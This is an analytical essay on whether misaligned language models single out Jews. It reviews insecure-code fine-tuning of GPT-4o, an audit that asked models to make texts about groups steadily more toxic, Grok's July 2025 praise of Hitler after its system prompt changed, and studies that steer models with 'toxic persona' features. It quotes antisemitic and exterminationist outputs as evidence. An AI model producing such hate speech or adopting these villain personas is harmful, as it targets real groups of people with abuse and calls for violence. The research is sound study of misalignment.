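The ratings also have problems. The novelist prompt practically invited the model to base a personality on a name. The biographies also mention jobs. In an example from Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), Zachary Oppenheimer is an ambitious financial analyst, while Curtis Stewart "brings history to life". Raters may have judged Oppenheimer privileged because of his profession, in which case part of the result reflects a stereotype about which jobs Jews have.

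Gutman told the university that "any group's latent portrait can be extracted the same way" and that she suspects many would be similarly troubling. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* offers evidence for this. Researchers gave models texts in African American English without mentioning race. The adjectives that older models such as GPT-2 associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which also appeared in American surveys of racial stereotypes from 1933 and 1951. That portrait expresses contempt, whereas the portrait of Jews is closer to envy.

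### A comparison across groups

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for comparing many groups by one method. It draws on about 650,000 short stories written by 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt specified a situation, such as a job interview, and one attribute of the main character, such as a religion or an income level. The model filled in the rest. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's other attributes from a list of 19.

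The researchers looked for pairs of attributes with a lift of at least 2, meaning that fixing one attribute at least doubled the usual frequency of the other. They found 784 such associations with all the languages combined. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated how far each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and 118 associations passed the threshold for harm. The table shows some of those that involve religion.

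| Attribute in the prompt | Attribute the models added | Models (of 23) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 |
| Jewish | Job in business, finance or law | 9 | 2.4 |
| Christian | Sub-Saharan African origin | 18 | 3.4 |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | 2.7 |
| Low income | Muslim | 1 | 2.1 |
| Basic education | Hindu | 1 | 2.1 |

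Jews are the only religious group linked to wealth or finance in the harmful associations. This link is fairly common, but other stereotypes are more widespread. For example, all 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often.

The lift of 8.8 looks more dramatic than it is because it is a ratio of two percentages that may both be small. Suppose models made one character in 200 Jewish when the prompt left religion open. A lift of 8.8 would then mean that about one in 23 characters with jobs in business, finance or law was Jewish.

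Le Jeune and colleagues tested models from ten American, European and Chinese companies, and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. They think the models probably inherited these associations from shared pretraining data and similar post-training. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not trace any association back to a corpus. More capable models, as measured by user rankings in head-to-head comparisons, produced slightly more harmful associations, if anything.

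The harmful associations a model produced depended heavily on the language of the prompt. Roughly half of them appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In most of the statistically significant comparisons, models produced more harmful associations about a minority when the prompt was in a language whose speakers treat that minority as a protected group. Testing only in English could therefore mislead researchers about which groups a model is biased against.

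Le Jeune and colleagues also warn that one attribute can stand in for another. In English, the harmful associations about Christians seem to come from how the models portray working-class Latin American immigrants. The link between Jews and finance could likewise depend partly on another feature the stories share, such as a North American setting.

### Stereotypes and explanations

A stereotype links a group with a trait, such as Jews with finance, while an explanation links a group with an event through something the group supposedly did, such as causing a crash to profit from it. A model could learn the stereotype from novels, jokes and biographies of bankers without being trained on any conspiracy theories. It could then repeatedly give Jewish characters jobs in banks without ever suggesting that they had caused anything.

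The portrait that Gutman and Gilead found would suit a conspiracy theory, since a plotter has to be capable, powerful and cold. But it lacks most elements of a conspiracy narrative, including secrecy and an event to explain. *StereoTales* could not have detected a plot, because its 19 attributes are things like age, income and education.

In 2023, Halevy proposed a test for latent antisemitism that would measure how much a model agrees that Jews control the media, the economy and even the weather, and also that they are greedy, dirty, dishonest or financially successful. Anyone who uses it to study conspiracy theories should score the claims about control separately, since a model could get a high total from the other items alone.

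Even agreement with a claim about control might be a memorised slogan. Invented events offer a stricter test. Many web texts blame Jews for the attacks of September 11, and a model could repeat them, but no training text could name the culprits behind a bridge collapse that researchers invented after the model was trained. If a base model is given a passage that treats the collapse as a plot, it may assign Jews a much higher probability of being the culprits than Muslims or Freemasons. If that gap is larger than the difference in how often the model mentions these groups anyway, the model has learned a pattern it can extend to new subjects.

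There is better evidence that models have learned conspiratorial thinking in general. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) asked four open models to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with 126 statements from psychologists' questionnaires, including the one by Bruder and colleagues. On average, the models agreed moderately that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8) and that there are no coincidences (3.4), and they disagreed with statements about UFOs (2.2). They were roughly neutral about the power of secret groups. One of the four, a version of Google's Gemma 3 without its safeguards, agreed more strongly than the others.

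These scores are hard to interpret. Many people who believe in no conspiracy would agree that politicians usually hide their true motives. The models also agreed with statements in favour of open-minded thinking, so they may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. They did stand out on the claim that seemingly unconnected events often result from secret activities, which they rated at 3.8, while people in the 2013 study by Bruder and colleagues averaged 2.9 on the same scale.

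In another experiment, Corso and colleagues instructed a model to hold a list of conspiracy beliefs on one theme, then asked it about every theme. Average agreement rose above 4.5 on all five conspiracy themes and hardly changed on the control questions. Because the researchers tested every combination of themes, the models can't have been merely repeating their instructions. People who believe one conspiracy theory also tend to believe others, and the models likewise extended their beliefs from one theme to the rest.

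Corso and colleagues accept that a model is working as intended when it adopts the beliefs in its instructions. They are concerned that the models did so without refusing, although developers usually train assistants to refuse overt racism. If post-training suppresses slurs more thoroughly than conspiratorial reasoning, the conspiratorial reasoning may emerge more readily when trained values weaken. But the questionnaires measure general suspicion, not belief in a Jewish plot, so the scores don't show whom a conspiratorial model would accuse.

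## Which groups misaligned models attack

To learn which group a model would accuse if its trained values weakened, researchers have to weaken those values themselves or use a model whose values someone else has weakened, then record which groups it attacks.

The simplest method is to ask a model the same question about many groups and compare the answers. This measures elicited hostility. Researchers can also ask questions that name no group, such as questions about a bank failure or a dull afternoon, and count how often the model attacks each group anyway. This measures unprompted drift, and it more directly tests the idea that a degraded model can apply a story about Jews to almost any subject. Drift is harder to interpret because models mention some groups more often than others even in harmless answers, so a group could be the most frequent target only because it comes up more.

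It also matters whether the user asked for hostility. A model that writes abuse on request has weak safeguards but is still following an instruction. The model in the insecure-code experiment gave malicious answers to harmless questions.

Most of the evidence about attacks on Jews comes from three cases. AE Studio, which sells AI alignment services, questioned a misaligned model about many groups in turn. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to make statements about one group more hostile and recorded which other groups the models added. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, publicly praised Hitler.

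| Case | Did the user name Jews? | Did anyone ask for hostility? | What changed the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio | Yes, and other groups in turn | No | Fine-tuning on insecure code |
| Dutta and colleagues | Usually not | Yes | The request itself |
| Grok | Not at first, but one account had a Jewish-sounding surname | Not directly, but xAI's instructions permitted offence | New instructions |

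Only AE Studio studied emergent misalignment, and it measured hostility elicited by prompts. The models in the audit and the Grok episode did drift towards Jews as targets, but they were following instructions. None of the three shows how often a model with degraded values brings up Jews unprompted.

### The AE Studio test

Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio described their test in The Wall Street Journal in June 2025. Like Betley and colleagues, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and no hate speech. According to The Jerusalem Post, they then asked the model more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures of named groups, including Jews, Christians, Hispanics, Asians and Arabs.

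Misaligned models gave extremely hostile answers about Jews more often than about any other group, and nearly five times as often as they gave negative answers about Black people. But questions about white people produced the most concerning answers overall.

Jews therefore rank first by severity of attacks, and white people by number of attacks. These rankings can easily differ. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers about each of two groups. If 300 answers about the first group are objectionable, including 20 calls for murder, and 150 about the second are objectionable, including 100 calls for murder, then the first group ranks higher by number and the second by severity.

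Severity is the better guide to danger, since a call for murder is more dangerous than an insult. Later accounts repeated this measure. The Yeshiva World's *AI vs. Jews* quotes a report by Julia Senkfor of the American Security Fund, which found more "severely harmful outputs" towards Jews than towards any other group tested. The article doesn't mention the fine-tuning, so readers could easily conclude that ordinary GPT-4o behaved this way.

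The result for white people is ambiguous because an answer can be concerning without being hostile to the group in the question. If a model answered that it hoped white people would rule over everyone else, the answer would presumably count as concerning, but its targets would be all the other groups. If many of the answers were like this, white people were not the main victims even by number of answers. Counting the targets properly would require a separate label for the group each answer attacks.

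Berg and Rosenblatt's fivefold ratio compares extreme hostility to Jews with negative answers about Black people. If "negative" is the broader category, the gap in extreme hostility alone would be even larger. The same ratio could describe a model with rates of 50% and 10%, or one with rates of 1% and 0.2%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless both rates were tiny. If the researchers had divided 10,000 questions evenly among ten groups, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. That could explain a small difference between two groups, but not a fivefold difference between rates of several per cent.

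The main source of uncertainty is that all the answers came from one model, and asking more questions can't remove it. Fine-tuning GPT-4o again on the same examples in a different order would produce a somewhat different model, and another company's model might rank the groups differently. The size of emergent misalignment varies widely between models, so there is little reason to expect the ranking of targets to stay the same.

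The wording of the questions probably also influenced the answers. A question about a group's future prompts the model to describe a plan for that group, and a model playing a villain could respond with the most notorious such plan in its training text, the Nazi murder of the Jews. The antisemitic conspiracy story explains events, but the researchers didn't ask for explanations. If they had asked who caused a recession or who commits the most crime, the model might have ranked the groups differently.

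Grading could also introduce error. A human or language-model grader may judge the same sentence more severely when it concerns Jews, because the Holocaust makes any threat to them sound worse. One reader of AE Studio's published answers complained online that some harmless ones, including a wish for everybody to get along, appeared under antisemitism. A few such mistakes would not produce a fivefold gap, but independent graders should still check the labels. Researchers could replace each group's name with a placeholder before grading, although some answers would still reveal the group through references to Israel or gas chambers.

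Another test in Senkfor's report makes this pattern surprising in GPT-4o. According to The Jerusalem Post, researchers tested how far four ordinary models, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, agreed with 86 statements related to antisemitism and hostility to Israel. All except GPT showed more bias on conspiracy theories about Jews than on other conspiracy theories. AE Studio's result therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate a bias that was already visible in GPT's answers. Post-training may have hidden the bias, or the two tests may have measured different things, since agreeing with a conspiracy theory is different from expressing a wish to harm a group.

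The fourth premise is that models whose values degrade attack Jews more than other groups. The AE Studio test supports this only for one model, one type of question and the most extreme answers.

### How hostility moves from one group to another

Dutta and colleagues began with short sentences saying that the members of a group were nice or not nice. They covered 1,266 groups: 50 religions, 193 nationalities and 1,023 ethnic groups. They asked a model to make a sentence more toxic, allowed it to add other targets, and then repeated the request with the model's own output. A run ended when a safety filter blocked the text or the model repeated itself.

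The researchers studied Google's PaLM 2 most thoroughly. It produced at least one toxic text in 93% of 75,960 runs and continued for about five rounds on average. Nine openly available models, including Mistral, Vicuna and Alpaca, also wrote extreme abuse. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 resisted the method. Google strengthened PaLM 2's safeguards after the researchers reported the problem. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how easily a current model would comply.

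The targets the models added are more informative than the models' compliance. The first rewrite always concerned the starting group, but later ones often attacked groups the researchers had not mentioned. The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism* reports that Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh, a computer scientist on the team, told CNN that Jews were "one of the top three groups that the LLMs actually go after". When a run began with a very different group, a model would start attacking Jews within the second or third step.

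The models also attacked other groups. PaLM 2 often added women, immigrants and LGBTQ+ people to its targets, although none of these was a starting group. Muslims and Black people were also frequent targets. Jews were therefore one of several common targets, and the published results do not show that they were the most common.

The choice of starting groups may have encouraged these changes of target. More than four-fifths were ethnic groups, many of them small. The web contains little English hate speech about the Afema people, for example, so a model that has to make a text about them more hateful has little material to draw on. It can easily make the text more extreme by adding a group that people often insult online. A switch to Jews could therefore result from the amount of antisemitic text in the training data, without conspiracy theories playing a special role.

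The researchers also invited the models to add targets. When they removed this invitation, PaLM 2 still added groups, but fewer. In one such run, a text about the Afema people became a call to eradicate several other groups. The drift therefore came partly from the model and partly from the request.

PaLM 2's safety filter complicates comparisons between groups. It blocked 23.8% of the first requests about religious groups, but only 5.4% of those about ethnic groups. Runs about religions also ended earlier, after an average of 3.5 rounds compared with 5.2 for ethnic groups. The unblocked text is therefore not a fair sample of what the model would have written without a filter. If the filter was especially sensitive to hatred of Jews, the audit understates how often the model attacked them.

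A group can appear often in the output without being an attractor, an end state that a system reaches from many different starting points. The audit has led some readers to think of antisemitism as one, but runs that began with a stereotype about Jews also moved on to other targets. In one printed example, the model went on to insult women and another group. If models shift away from Jews as readily as they shift toward them, the hostility is just circulating among familiar targets.

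The researchers' dataset of 1.3 million model responses could settle whether antisemitism is an attractor for misaligned models. For every pair of groups, one could count how often runs move from the first to the second and how often they move back. If antisemitism is an attractor, runs would move to Jews from many unrelated groups and stay there, with later rounds intensifying the attack on Jews instead of adding new targets. The same calculation for women, Muslims and Black people would show whether this pattern is unique to Jews.

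Even a clear result would not show how misaligned models behave, because the models in the audit produced hateful content on request, just as the jailbroken model in the study by Betley and colleagues complied with harmful requests. Their outputs show which targets a model associates with hate, but not whether it would attack anyone without being asked.

### Grok in July 2025

In the weeks before the episode, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On Sunday, July 6, xAI updated Grok's system prompt (text the model receives before each user's message), as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. In the new version, xAI told Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things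 on X?*).

Two days later, a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok's reply pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use when they see a Jewish name. When users asked what it meant, Grok called the remark a nod to a "pattern-noticing meme", CBS News reported, and claimed that people with such surnames kept appearing in left-wing activism against white people.

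A user then asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with this problem, and Grok named Hitler. When asked why, it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler". According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

The episode combines both kinds of hostility. The first reply was unprompted drift in that the post was about a flood and did not mention Jews, but the account's surname gave Grok a cue. The praise of Hitler was partly elicited. The user went along with Grok's claim that there was a problem and asked for a twentieth-century figure to solve it, which made Hitler an obvious answer, though Grok could still have rejected the premise.

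xAI blamed a software update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. It brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it stayed in place for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of these instructions was to "reply to the post just like a human", and another was to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, as ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* reports. The company concluded that they had made Grok susceptible to users' extremist views. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

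This account is plausible. A model that tries to answer a post as another user would has to imitate the people in the thread, even when they are antisemites. The timing also fits, since the update would have ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on July 8, roughly when Grok began to disown its posts. But the public change to the system prompt had come only a day before the update, so the timing cannot show which set of instructions contributed more to the antisemitic posts.

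None of this was emergent misalignment, which results from fine-tuning. xAI said that the fault lay in the instructions given to the model, and that engineers fixed it by removing the code that supplied them. The instructions were also directly related to the behaviour. Offensive posts from a chatbot told to be politically incorrect are much less surprising than praise for Nazis from a model trained on faulty code.

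Grok's training may still have contributed. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories can be rampant. That would help explain what Grok wrote once the instructions allowed it, but it would not mean that a narrow fine-tuning dataset was the cause.

Unprompted remarks from a public chatbot are weak evidence of what a model has learned, as an earlier incident shows. In May 2025, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with comments on a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Without seeing the prompt, users could not tell whether the comments came from such an instruction or from a tendency of the model.

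The July episode also lacks a comparison between groups. Grok may have singled out Jewish surnames because of its training data, the account that started the exchange, or the surrounding posts. Researchers could separate these causes by giving a model the same instructions with threads about other groups and with threads that contain no hostility. If it still brought up Jews in reply to a neutral post by someone with an Irish surname, the users' influence would be a poor explanation.

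### Conspiracy and violence in the answers

If antisemitic conspiracy narratives lead misaligned models to attack Jews, the models' hostile output about Jews should contain those narratives more often than their output about other groups does.

AE Studio's results are the least informative on this point. The Jerusalem Post reports that the hostile answers about Jews included both conspiracy theories and violence, but gives no proportions. The questions about the future would have favoured violence, because a threat answers them directly, unlike a theory about who controls the banks.

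Dutta and colleagues describe calls for ethnic cleansing as a central theme of the abuse against Jews. The racist texts often described their targets as inferior, violent or lazy and included demands for segregation and discrimination. But violent language was common against every kind of target. About 65% of PaLM 2's toxic texts contained a phrase such as "should be" or "must", and "exterminated" was a frequent continuation. The violence partly reflects the method, because a model that has to make each text worse than the last will eventually produce calls for killing.

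The audit's word associations are better evidence of conspiracy theories. The researchers trained word embeddings on the toxic texts to find which words the models used in similar ways. The ten words closest to "jews" included "conspiring", "scheming" and "conniving", along with "greedy" and "parasitic". No other group's list contained words for secret plotting. The list for Muslims included "terrorists" and "fanatical", and the list for atheists included "godless" and "immoral". The lists for Christians, Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists consisted mostly of other religious groups.

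This differs from the human hate speech that Yoder and colleagues studied, where the most distinctive words about Jews concerned the Holocaust and none concerned secret control. The difference may arise because the models were also trained on books, articles and long forum posts, which have more room for a theory than a short insult does. The two studies also chose their words by different methods, so the lists are only roughly comparable. Calling someone "scheming" also describes a trait and does not explain an event, as a conspiracy theory would.

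In an appendix, Dutta and colleagues print three of PaLM 2's attacks on Jews. One blames Jews for the fall of civilisation, and another claims that they control the media and the banks. The third is the clearest example of a model attributing unrelated events to one supposed plot, as it blames Jews for both the communist revolution in Vietnam and the Black Lives Matter movement. Two of the texts call for extermination, and the other urges readers to fight back. The researchers chose these texts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such writing was.

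Holocaust denial is the only related theme that the researchers counted. The word "Holocaust" appeared in 10,484 of the toxic texts, and a language model judged that 94.9% of those 10,484 texts misrepresented it, either by denying it or by blaming Jews for it. A manual check of 200 texts supported the model's judgments. Denial usually takes the form of a conspiracy theory, because it implies that a great many people faked the evidence. One of PaLM 2's texts included the claim that they did this to gain power.

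Grok's posts mostly insinuated the conspiracy theory. Posts about a pattern in surnames suggested that Jews acted together against white people, but described no plan or means of control. By the five criteria for a conspiracy theory, they had a hidden agent and an intention to harm, but readers had to infer both. Other posts were closer to the classic story, including one that accused Jews of running Hollywood. Grok then used the supposed pattern to justify violence, by praising Hitler as someone who would spot it and act on it. Coders should record both conspiracy and violence, because either label alone would miss this connection.

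CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* found that antisemitic content made with AI was more than twice as likely to feature violence against Jews as antisemitic content that users had made themselves. The difference may reflect the users of image and text generators more than the models, because people chose what to request and what to post. Someone who wants to show violence may turn to AI because violence is hard to depict in other ways.

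Conspiracy theories and violence therefore appear together in all three cases. But nobody has published what share of the hostile answers about each group allege a conspiracy, so the lift defined for human hate speech cannot be calculated for misaligned models either.

### Newer models

Research on emergent misalignment in 2026 has rarely compared the groups that models attack. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes experiments on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers trained some models on insecure code adapted from the dataset of Betley and colleagues, and others on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They studied whether the models could describe their own misalignment, not which groups the models attacked.

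The ADL has tested more recent models on antisemitism, but it did not degrade their values first. The OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the ADL ranked Grok last of six leading models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content. The ranking compares companies' safeguards, whereas the fourth premise concerns differences between targets.

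Another ADL project, *The Safety Divide*, tested openly available models as a malicious user would, with loaded questions about Jews and money and requests for arguments that the Holocaust never happened. The answers are the strongest form of elicited hostility, because the prompts supplied both the target and the stereotype. They show that the safeguards were weak, but a model that complied might have defamed Muslims or Hindus just as readily.

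Repeating AE Studio's comparison on 2026 models would be fairly cheap, and the repeat could also include models trained on the trivia dataset. If models trained on wrong trivia answers single out the same groups as models trained on insecure code, the ranking of groups probably doesn't depend on anything specific to code. Training several copies of each model, with the examples in a different order each time, would show how much the ranking changes by chance.

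Some questions should name a group, some should mention no group, and some should ask for the cause of an invented event. Asking the original models the same questions would give a baseline for how often each group comes up. If a misaligned model threatens Jews when asked about their future but never mentions them when asked about a bridge collapse, that would support the fourth premise only in its elicited form. If it blames Jews for the collapse much more often than it blames other groups, that would be the missing evidence of unprompted drift.

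## Why a misaligned model might turn to antisemitism

According to the fifth premise, misaligned models attack Jews more than other groups because antisemitism offers an explanation of events. The AE Studio test found this difference in one model's most extreme answers but did not show its cause. At least four other causes are plausible. Hostile text about Jews may simply be common. A model in a villain's persona may imitate the Nazis. Fine-tuning may remove restraints and expose whatever the model learned from the web, or it may reverse the lessons safety training stressed most.

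### What would make antisemitism an attractor

Hostility to Jews is an attractor for a misaligned model if conversations on many unrelated subjects reach it much more often than they do with the original model, and then rarely leave it, even when the user changes the subject.

Suppose researchers let a model continue a text for many rounds and label each round as hostile to Jews or not. Let *a* be the chance that a non-hostile round is followed by a hostile one, and *b* the chance that a hostile round is followed by a non-hostile one. If both chances stay constant, the long-run share of hostile rounds is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and a run of hostile rounds lasts 1 / *b* rounds on average.

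| Pattern (invented numbers) | *a* | *b* | Share of hostile rounds | Average spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, brief spells | 20% | 60% | 25% | 1.7 rounds |
| Rare, long spells | 2% | 6% | 25% | 17 rounds |
| Attractor | 20% | 2% | 91% | 50 rounds |

Counting only hostile rounds gives 25% for both the brief spells and the long ones. Most tests of emergent misalignment collect single answers, so they can't measure *b*. The audit by Dutta and colleagues ran for several rounds, but its published results don't include these rates.

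The idea of an attractor can also apply to training, where the starting points are fine-tuning datasets instead of conversation topics. Antisemitism would be an attractor if models trained on bad code, bad medical advice and wrong trivia answers all became hostile to Jews, and if a little further training did not remove the hostility.

### How fine-tuning could select a persona

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) treat an AI assistant as a character that the underlying model has learned to write. Each fine-tuning example is evidence about that character. As in Evans's account of the insecure-code experiment, insecure code suggests malice, so training on it makes the model more likely to answer as a malicious character. The same reasoning applies to a model trained to use archaic names for birds, which may also state that the United States has 38 states, because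 both habits suit a nineteenth-century writer.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the idea precise. The new weight of a persona is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability that this persona would have written the training data:

new weight = (old weight × probability of the data) / (sum of these products over all personas)

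The table applies the formula to a model with three personas. All the numbers are invented.

| Persona | Starting weight | Chance of writing insecure code | Weight after 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 98% | 5% | 89.1% | 48.5% | 8.9% |
| Villain | 1% | 50% | 9.1% | 49.5% | 90.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

In the first example, the products are 4.9% for the assistant (98% × 5%), 0.5% for the villain and 0.1% for the conspiracy theorist, which add up to 5.5%. The villain's new weight is 0.5 divided by 5.5, or 9.1%.

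The conspiracy theorist persona never gains much probability, because believing in secret plots hardly makes anyone more likely to sabotage code. Suppose that, when a user asks about Jews, the conspiracy theorist gives an antisemitic answer half the time, the villain 4% of the time and the assistant never. After three examples of insecure code, the model would give antisemitic answers about 4% of the time, and roughly ten in eleven of those would come from the villain. If persona selection works like this, insecure code brings out antisemitism mostly by making the model act like a general-purpose villain.

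The formula also fits the classroom comparison in the original experiment, in which the user asks for vulnerable code to teach a class. A helpful assistant is about as likely as a villain to supply that code, so training on these examples leaves the balance between the two personas unchanged, and the model does not become misaligned.

Real fine-tuning only resembles Bayesian updating. With 6,000 examples, the formula would give the villain persona almost all the weight, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the main questions only 20% of the time. The examples are also too similar to count as 6,000 separate pieces of evidence, and a real model has no fixed list of personas.

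### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence for the part of the formula about how well a persona predicts the data. The paper identifies a "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o and shows that artificially strengthening it in the original model made the answers in every bad-advice dataset more probable and those in almost every good-advice dataset less probable. Training on bad advice therefore rewards a model for strengthening the toxic persona, even if nothing else changes.

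The OpenAI researchers found the persona with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activity at each token as a combination of a few features. This one used 64 features out of a possible 2.1 million. The researchers trained it on the base version of GPT-4o because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice and measured each feature's activity on 44 test questions before and after. To find out which features affect behaviour, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and used them to steer the model, adding a feature's direction to its internal activity while it was writing. The toxic persona had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

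The feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Most of the other nine features with the largest effect on misalignment concern sarcasm or fiction. None of the ten has a label that mentions Jews, conspiracies or the causes of events.

Nazis appear in the texts that activate the toxic persona. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) prints three of the passages that activate it most strongly, under the labels "Nazi war criminal", "Fiction villain" and "Misogynist". In the first, a German fighter pilot jokes about firing on an English market town, but the passage doesn't mention Jews.

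The steered model's published answers are similar. When the researchers asked which historical events it would change, it proposed enslaving and killing more Native people in North America. When asked to design a religion, it described one that treats women and children as possessions. These few examples contain racism and misogyny but no hostility to Jews. However, the researchers chose them to illustrate the persona and did not count how often it targeted each group.

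### Where the features come from

If the personas exist before fine-tuning, something in the pretraining corpus must have produced them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of web page responsible. They fine-tuned four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time.

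Of the 126 candidate features selected across the four models, 25 caused misalignment when strengthened. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Google's Gemma 3, which produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than fine-tuning had. Other effective features have labels such as "megalomaniacal declarations" and "propagandistic praise". Many involve pursuing power and treating ethical limits as obstacles.

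None of the 25 feature labels mentions Jews or conspiracy theories. The closest features are one for clandestine operations, such as heists and assassinations, and one for phrases that challenge conventional wisdom. At their best settings, these produced misaligned answers 12.5% and 7.5% of the time. A feature for moralising about gender and sexuality reached 35%. If the labels are a guide, these models' misalignment is more closely tied to beliefs about gender than to beliefs about Jews.

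Vetter and colleagues may have missed a relevant feature, however, because they chose most candidates by hand and prioritized labels about jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation and sarcasm. A feature for secret plots could have become more active without anyone testing it.

To trace 23 of the effective features to web text, the team measured how strongly each activated on one million pages, sampled equally from 24 topics in an open corpus. The pages that activated them most included fan-site descriptions of dark fictional characters, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Many of these pages were blog posts on political or morally charged subjects.

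The published themes include neither Jews nor conspiracy theories. This is weak evidence that the pages contain no such text, because the team did not list the pages or count the groups those pages attack, and political blogs are likely to discuss both subjects. The four models' training data is also secret, so the pages show what kind of text activates the features but not which documents created them.

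Vetter and colleagues then tested whether training on the pages could itself cause misalignment. They removed web clutter such as menus, paired the pages with suitable questions, and fine-tuned three of the models on up to 1,000 of the resulting exchanges. No model gave misaligned answers more than 4.6% of the time, and the one that reached that rate answered incoherently about a third of the time.

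The same pages worked better when the team used GPT-4o mini to turn each one into a new question and answer with the same content and tone. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these synthetic dialogues, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and few incoherent ones. The misalignment rate was only 4.0% with dialogues based on random pages, so the villainous content mattered as well as the format.

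Wang and colleagues had already found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten human-written datasets, including vulnerable code and wrong answers to maths problems. Once they excluded incoherent models, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona was barely active.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect the assistant to a persona already formed in pretraining. Synthetic dialogues do this well because they put the villain's words in the assistant's style, while web pages may be too different from anything an assistant writes. If this is right, antisemitic web pages would affect a misaligned model mainly by teaching it what certain characters say, before fine-tuning makes the assistant resemble one of them. Nobody has tested this with conspiracy theories. Researchers could write dialogues based on antisemitic conspiracy pages and on equally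 hostile pages that allege no conspiracy, then compare how far each set shifts a model's answers on other subjects.

### Whether there is one misaligned persona

Several papers from 2026 question whether fine-tuning selects a single, consistent misaligned persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model separately on six harmful datasets and asked it whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fit it better. It nearly always chose the misaligned AI after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, but always chose the aligned AI after training on insecure code or on harmful legal or security advice.

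The insecure-code model still gave at least one harmful answer, out of ten, to 65% of the test questions. But when the researchers showed it one of its most harmful answers beside an alternative, it identified the harmful one as its own only 14% of the time.

This fits poorly with the idea that training on insecure code, as AE Studio did, turns a model into a self-declared villain. But real antisemites rarely think of themselves as evil, and many believe they are defending their country against a plot. A model that writes hateful answers and describes itself as good could be behaving like an ideologue. The Qwen result doesn't show whether it was, because the researchers did not examine what the harmful answers said about Jews.

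*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing 100 different characters. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. The share rose to 48% after training on secure code and to 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, though training on secure code caused much of that change too.

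A general shift towards extremes could help explain AE Studio's result without any special attraction to antisemitism. Suppose the original GPT-4o was slightly more inclined to hostility towards Jews than towards other groups. If fine-tuning then pushed its answers to the ends of the scale, a small difference in tone could become a large difference in the number of extreme answers, which is what AE Studio's headline comparison counted. Costa and Vicente measured questionnaire ratings, so it is unknown whether open-ended answers about groups change in the same way.

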